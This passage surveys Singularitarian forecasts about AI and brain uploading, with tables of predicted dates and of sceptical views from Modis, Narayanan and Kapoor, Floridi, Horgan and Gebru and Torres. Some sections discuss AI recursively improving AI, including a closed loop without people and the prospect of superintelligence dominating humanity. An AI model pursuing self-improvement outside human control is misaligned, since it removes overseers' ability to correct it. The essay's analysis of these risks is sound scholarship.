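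Vinge's essay also contains checkable predictions. If no singularity were coming, he wrote, improvements in computer hardware would begin to level off early in the 2000s because people couldn't manage the complexity of designing it, and nothing would ever "wake up". Processor speeds did stall in the middle of that decade, but engineers put more processors on each chip and total computing power kept growing. Most participants in the 1992 workshop he attended accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). One common figure for the brain, also found in Caviola and Saad's survey, is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The fastest supercomputer reached that in 2008. Anyone who thinks single neurons do much more computing than that figure implies can still reject the comparison.

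Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks more plausible than it once did. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, and the judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor about the Turing test has stricter rules, which give each judge two hours with every candidate. But a Turing test measures only conversation. If human-level AI means a machine that can do everything a person can, including physical work such as plumbing, three years is a short time to develop it.

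Predictions about brains have a much poorer record. In 2005 Kurzweil expected tiny robots to be scanning brains from the inside during the 2020s. In his 2024 book he expects robots to enter the brain in the 2030s, about a decade later. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who is not a Singulatarian, said that researchers could build a working model of a human brain within ten years. The European Union then funded the Human Brain Project, which he helped to found, from 2013 to 2023. A participant in Caviola and Saad's survey cites part of it as an example of a project that failed to meet its goals.

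Experts have lately underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is a reason to take early Singulatarian dates for AI more seriously. It is no reason to think that neuroscientists are underestimating progress toward brain emulation, where the optimists were the ones who turned out wrong. Training an AI takes data and chips, which companies buy in vast quantities, whereas copying a brain takes measurements that nobody yet knows how to make.

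The median participant gave a 4.5 per cent chance that a digital mind would exist by the end of 2025. That date has passed, but predictions about digital minds can't be scored because nobody knows whether one exists.

| Event | Singulatarian date | Expert median | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 (Kurzweil) | 2047 for every task, 2050 for AGI | AI proves famous conjectures but can't do every human task |
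| Superhuman intelligence or singularity | Before 2000 (Good), 2005–2030 (Vinge), 2045 (Kurzweil), 2063–2213 (Aaronson's range) | None in these surveys | Superhuman in some fields, with AI speeding up AI research |
| First digital mind | No agreed date | 2050 | Nobody can tell |
| Robots that scan a brain from inside | 2020s, later the 2030s (Kurzweil) | None in these surveys | Not built |
| Emulated worm | No agreed date | 2045 | Wiring mapped, about half the neurons recorded at once |
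| Emulated mouse | No agreed date | 2065 | About 0.2 per cent of the brain's wiring mapped |
| Emulated human | End of the 2030s (Kurzweil) | 2125 | Less than a millionth of the brain's wiring mapped |

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could come as early as 2027. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, and Vinge's window closes at the end of 2030, so within about four years it will be clear whether most of the Singulatarian predictions about AI were right. Their date for uploading is a decade later.

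## How the position compares with sceptical views

Sceptics reject the Singulatarian position for different reasons. Some doubt that machines will ever think as well as people. Others expect very capable machines but doubt that anyone could survive a move into one. Others think the idea is a religion. Whether the events of 2026 should trouble sceptics depends on which part of the position they reject.

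### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who don't. Each camp has a strong and a weak version. Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he thinks the change is inevitable, while Bostrom is a weak one because he thinks it is only likely. Weak sceptics accept that people can forecast technology over very long periods, but predict a different course. Strong sceptics think such forecasts are worthless, or at least a poor use of time. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, won't estimate the effects of AI more than ten years ahead.

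The leading weak sceptic is Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Modis holds that whatever grows under competition eventually levels off, so human progress as a whole is probably about halfway up one big S-curve. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

Past data can hardly settle whether growth is exponential or will level off. On a simple S-curve with a ceiling *K*, a quantity *x* grows at the rate *r*(1 − *x*/*K*), while on an exponential curve it grows at the constant rate *r*. At 1 per cent of its ceiling, the S-curve is still growing 99 per cent as fast as the exponential, and few historical measurements are precise enough to detect the difference. Forecasters therefore have to guess the ceiling. In 2005 Modis cautiously guessed that internet use would stabilise at around 72 per cent, but in the United States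 it is now about 92 per cent.

Fisher and Severini trace these disputes to three questions: whether intelligence can be non-biological and whether we could recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether new ideas will outpace the bottlenecks that slow progress. They doubt that science can answer any of them, but that now looks too pessimistic. AI systems have since solved famous open problems, which answers the part of the first question about ability, at least in mathematics. METR's work at Anthropic is an early attempt to measure part of the third.

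The scheme fits the five premises of the Singulatarian position only loosely. The first and third questions are mostly about the first premise, the feedback loop. The first question also touches on substrate independence, but Fisher and Severini treat intelligence and consciousness together there. They count Searle among those who deny non-biological intelligence, although his main point was that a program could behave intelligently without understanding anything. None of the three questions is about scanning a brain or whether the person survives, and Fisher and Severini deliberately leave aside whether the outcome would be good. The scheme would therefore class a philosopher who is certain that AI will remake the world and that uploading kills people as a transformationalist.

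Fisher and Severini also suspect that weak transformationalists get their confidence from strong ones. Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil in *Superintelligence* and relied on the expert poll of 2012–13 instead. But only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. These are fair reasons for caution about the poll, though the most-cited AI researchers, polled as a separate group, gave a median date only ten years later than the rest.

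### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a rival picture of the future in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that its largest effects on society will take decades. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit:

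- *Invention.* Researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
- *Innovation.* Companies turn the method into products.
- *Adoption.* A person or firm decides to use a product.
- *Diffusion.* Use spreads through the economy while organisations, professions and laws change to accommodate it.

Electric power shows how far apart these stages can be. Factories took about forty years to gain much from it because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives another example, air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment even though the harm from the delay is obvious. Better computers have been available for decades, so a cleverer one wouldn't help much.

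Narayanan and Kapoor reject the Singulatarian picture of a sudden break in history. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They also don't think machines improving machines would produce it, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie mostly outside the AI. They take no position on uploading.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is an unusual view of human ability. They argue that people are capable mainly because of their tools, and that AI is one of those tools, so better AI makes people more capable too. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Testing these predictions fairly depends heavily on which tools the people may use. If the human team may consult the best AI, it can always match the machine by copying its answer.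 Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this by specifying teams with "simple automated tools", which makes the contest fair but also makes their definition of human ability less interesting.

They also hold that new capabilities are not evidence against their view. They write that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt it, just as the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025 shouldn't have persuaded anyone of it. This is consistent, because their claim is about the effects of AI. The mathematical proofs of 2026 therefore can't refute it, and anyone testing it has to look at what people do with AI.

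### Rapid progress and slow adoption

Surveys of American workers mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports for Gallup that 53 per cent of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily. Frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate or how hard they have to think. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that 28 per cent used AI at least weekly in a separate study in which Gallup took part.

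Hours of use are more informative than numbers of users. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports from a national tracker that about 45 per cent of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May, up from 41 per cent six months earlier, but that it took up only 6.3 per cent of all working hours. According to the tracker, the time saved was 2.2 per cent of working hours, or about 53 minutes in a forty-hour week if spread evenly over everyone.

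Businesses also make limited use of AI. A quarter of American firms use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, although the share is above 60 per cent in computing and publishing. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reported that 37 per cent of companies had seen any effect of AI on their operating profit. Most workers either didn't use AI or used it only a little in a year when machines settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

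These figures are strong evidence against the expectation that society would change as fast as the models do, but they have much less bearing on the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. That loop can run without hospitals adopting AI, because it needs adoption only at a few companies, where it happened quickly. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its systems, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

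Salvaggio doubts that this amounts to self-improvement, and asks what the "self" refers to. He also points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on its progress and was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Such a company benefits if investors believe in an intelligence explosion. That is a reason to want outside checks, but METR had no shares to sell and saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

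Slow diffusion matters more for the later premises. Even if an AI designed a perfect brain scanner next year, a hospital would need permission to use it, and approval would be extremely hard to get for a procedure that destroys the patient's brain. Singulatarians who expect uploading soon after superhuman AI seldom allow time for regulatory approval.

### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more willing to say what would prove them wrong. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they admitted that their thesis was more likely to fail if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) made this condition part of the main argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He said the framework is right unless and until some discontinuity occurs, and he named recursive self-improvement as a possible one. He takes the possibility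 seriously but is not very worried about it.

In a note on Anthropic's published measurements of its own automation, Narayanan distinguishes between delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive improvement and an intelligence explosion. Each can happen without the next. For example, many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release new versions somewhat faster, but they still need people, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. Narayanan expects that AI will eventually do every task that someone can specify, leaving people with the work between tasks that nobody knows how to specify. But a closed loop without people could disrupt this division of work, and he suggests that governments regulate that loop instead of the amount of computing power a company may use.

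Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep growing quickly, and they do not dismiss Singulatarians as fantasists. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they announce a research organisation that will, among other things, look for early signs of recursive self-improvement. Their remaining doubt is about open-ended work, where answers cannot be checked automatically. When they had leading AI agents carry out AI research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

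Acemoglu had made a similar distinction. He argued that where there is no good information about what counts as success, AI has to learn from how people act, and so won't do better than they do. An AI can use a proof checker to find out at once whether a proof is correct, so the results in mathematics don't contradict him. Management, design and the choice of research questions are better tests of his argument. But the distinction isn't fixed. Companies can pay experts to judge open-ended work and train models on the judgements, and METR's estimate, if right, suggests that AI can speed up research a good deal without being able to do all of it.

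Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, takes a middle position in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that self-improvement is real and predicts a year or more of rapid progress, but doesn't expect it to lead to a sudden takeoff. This view is compatible with almost everything that Anthropic and OpenAI have measured.

### The replies

Several critics think "normal" is the wrong word even if the predictions are right. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a technology's effects can arrive gradually and the technology can still be unlike anything before it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan himself expects AI to automate a growing share of most occupations, which the internet never did.

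Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. They write that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title, though a less effective one. Narayanan also told his audience in Seoul, "We're not AI skeptics". Some sceptics also reject the label "normal technology". The education writer Audrey Watters, for example, called a November talk to a California State University series *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026).

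The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the disagreement depends on whether AI can come to do everything a person can do. If it can, no work will be left for people; otherwise, some will. Whenever somebody names a task that AI can't do, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

This argument is right about the crux but reaches its conclusion too quickly. Air traffic controllers still use old equipment even though better equipment could be built. Laws, habits and interest groups can keep people in jobs that machines could do, at least for a while. But the argument exposes a weakness in the four stages. Past technologies such as electric motors spread slowly because people had to reorganise firms around them, and the motors couldn't help with that. AI that covered the full range of human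 ability could redesign the factory, write the training manual and draft the new regulations. Only the need for people's agreement would then hold back its adoption.

### Floridi's two churches

The philosopher Luciano Floridi dismissed both sides in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence Is H.A.L.* (2015), ten years before *AI as Normal Technology*. He described a Church of Singularitarians, who believe in true AI, and a Church of "AItheists" such as Searle, who set out to prove it impossible.

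Floridi attributed three dogmas to the Singularitarian church: superintelligence will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, it may come to dominate humanity, and the present generation must prevent it or make it benign. This describes people who worry about AI better than Kurzweil, and it leaves out uploading. Floridi called true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible", since nobody had any idea how to begin building it or understood the brain well enough to try. He considered warnings about superintelligence a distraction from poverty, war and environmental damage.

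Luciano Floridi mocked exponential forecasts with a joke from *The Economist*. The average American turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30, so at that rate turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000. He also thought the AItheists, who deny that machines can think, had overreacted. He argued that computers can change the world without thinking, because people keep rearranging the world to suit them. A dishwasher cleans dishes without understanding them, and software that outperforms us at more and more tasks may be "no cleverer than a toaster". For Floridi, the danger lies in how humanity at large uses such software, which explains the "H.A.L." in his title.

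Floridi correctly predicted that no program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, by July 2018. His broader prediction was less accurate. He had treated our limited understanding of the brain as a main obstacle, but engineers built machines that converse and prove theorems without first overcoming it. He can answer that these machines act successfully without being intelligent, and he has since described AI as a new kind of agency rather than a new kind of intelligence. That may be true, but it is no longer very reassuring. If an unintelligent machine can do a century of mathematics in six months, one can reasonably worry about what else it might do. Floridi criticised Singularitarianism as irrefutable, but his own denial that machines are intelligent now risks becoming irrefutable too.

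### Whether it is a religion

Floridi spoke of churches as a joke, but many people seriously compare the singularitarian position to religion. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one, and quoted a phrase he credited to the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, "the rapture for nerds". (Some Christians believe that in the rapture Christ will take the faithful up to heaven.) In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writers. He argued that both groups feel trapped in a flawed world and imperfect bodies, and expect a new world in which they will have better bodies.

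Megan O'Gieblyn grew up an evangelical Christian, lost her faith, and then became fascinated by Kurzweil, before noticing that he was offering her much of what she had given up. Fisher and Severini note that she also found echoes of Teilhard de Chardin in Singulatarian writing, and possibly a direct historical link. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) prefer a comparison with alchemy. In *AI as Social Technology*, they quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", and complain that such writers treat AI as a magic solvent for human institutions.

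Kurzweil has answered that his views do resemble a religion, but that he didn't arrive at them by looking for a new faith. He began studying trends in technology to time his inventions, so that the parts he needed would be cheap enough when he finished. He doesn't always discourage the comparison, however, and replied "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

A claim's resemblance to religion doesn't show that it is false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it resembled the creation story in Genesis, but Lemaître was right about the hot, dense beginning. Whether a computer can support a mind likewise depends on how computers and minds work, regardless of why Singulatarians believe it can. Horgan also argued that neuroscientists were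 nowhere near working out how brains encode thoughts, and this scientific argument does count against uploading.

The likeness may explain why people believe. An idea that promises to cure ageing, bring back the dead and give life a purpose will attract people whether or not it is true, so a believer's enthusiasm is weak evidence for it. The promise also makes some premises more suspect than others. Somebody who is afraid of dying has a strong motive to believe that a copy would be the same person, whereas nobody needs to believe that machines can design better machines in order to cope with death.

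One can test the charge of wishful thinking against believers' behaviour. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the popular suspicion that forecasters put the singularity just inside their own lifetimes, and found no such pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Another test is how believers respond when a predicted date passes. Followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and when he didn't, some of them decided that the event had happened in heaven. Singulatarians have a mixed record. Yudkowsky abandoned his central belief, that a superintelligence would be good, without waiting for a date to pass. Vinge said in advance what he would expect to see if he were wrong. Kurzweil postponed his forecast for brain-scanning robots by a decade but kept 2045 as his date for the singularity.

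### The political critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres instead criticise the position as a political ideology. Their 2024 article argues against what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for a bundle of movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority.

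Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and intellectual origins in the eugenics of the early twentieth century. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres say that the movements still rank people by intelligence and hope for a superior species, and that this hope, more than any public need, is driving the race to build general AI. They argue that the race already harms people through badly paid data work and biased systems. They propose building systems for defined purposes instead, which engineers can test properly.

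Some of the historical links are real. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the 2010 Singularity Summit. But the bundle includes people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky, a Singularitarian and rationalist, now campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while Verdon's accelerationists want it as soon as possible. Many effective altruists give money to prevent malaria and do not want to be uploaded. In 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who write about technology from the left, compared the critique to a conspiracy theory and objected that it ignores the socialists and feminists who also hope for radical improvements to human life.

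An idea's origins are also a poor guide to whether it is true. Karl Pearson, who developed the standard measure of correlation, held a chair in eugenics, yet researchers still use the measure. A critic who condemns present-day Singulatarians has to show that they hold objectionable views now. Some do, but others want enhancement to be voluntary and open to everyone, as Yudkowsky's principle of globalism required in 2000, which is very different from forced sterilisation.

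The critique is more convincing about power. A few companies are building machines that could change everybody's life, some of the people in charge have utopian hopes that most of the public doesn't share, and nobody elected them. This complaint is serious regardless of Huxley's connection to eugenics. It concerns the fifth premise, that the outcome is worth wanting, and doesn't challenge the other four. If anything, it is more pressing if those four are true, because the people in charge could then do what they hope to do.

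### What very capable AI would change

Scepticism about whether machines could match human reasoning, such as Penrose's, has weakened most. Doubts about consciousness and personal identity are as strong as before, because no test of ability bears on them. An AI might find a new argument about whether a person would survive the transition, or settle a point of physics or neuroscience, but then its discovery, rather than its intelligence, would be the reason for people to change their minds.

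| Sceptical view | Premise it denies | Would it survive very capable AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can't match human reasoning (Penrose) | The feedback loop | No, and it is already in trouble |
| True AI is utterly implausible (Floridi) | The feedback loop | Only as a claim that capable machines aren't really intelligent |
| AI can't surpass people at open-ended work (Acemoglu) | The feedback loop | Not if the AI is capable at that work too |
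| Progress follows an S-curve (Modis) | Endless acceleration | Yes, but the ceiling could be far above human level |
| Returns to research diminish too fast (Thorstad) | The explosive form of the loop | Yes, if the machines improved steadily instead of explosively |
| AI is a normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Sudden change driven by the loop | Yes, unless a closed loop of self-improvement transformed society quickly |
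| Only living things are conscious (Seth) | Substrate independence | Yes |
| Physics may prevent exact copies of a brain (Aaronson) | Copying a brain | Yes, unless the AI helped to show that the quantum details don't matter |
| A copy is a different person (Olson) | Personal survival | Yes |
| The singularity is a religion (Horgan, Geraci) | None directly | Yes, as an account of why people believe |
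| The project serves a dangerous ideology (Gebru and Torres) | An outcome worth wanting | Yes, and it would matter more |
| Posthumans wouldn't keep ordinary humans (Torres) | An outcome worth wanting | Yes, and it would matter more |
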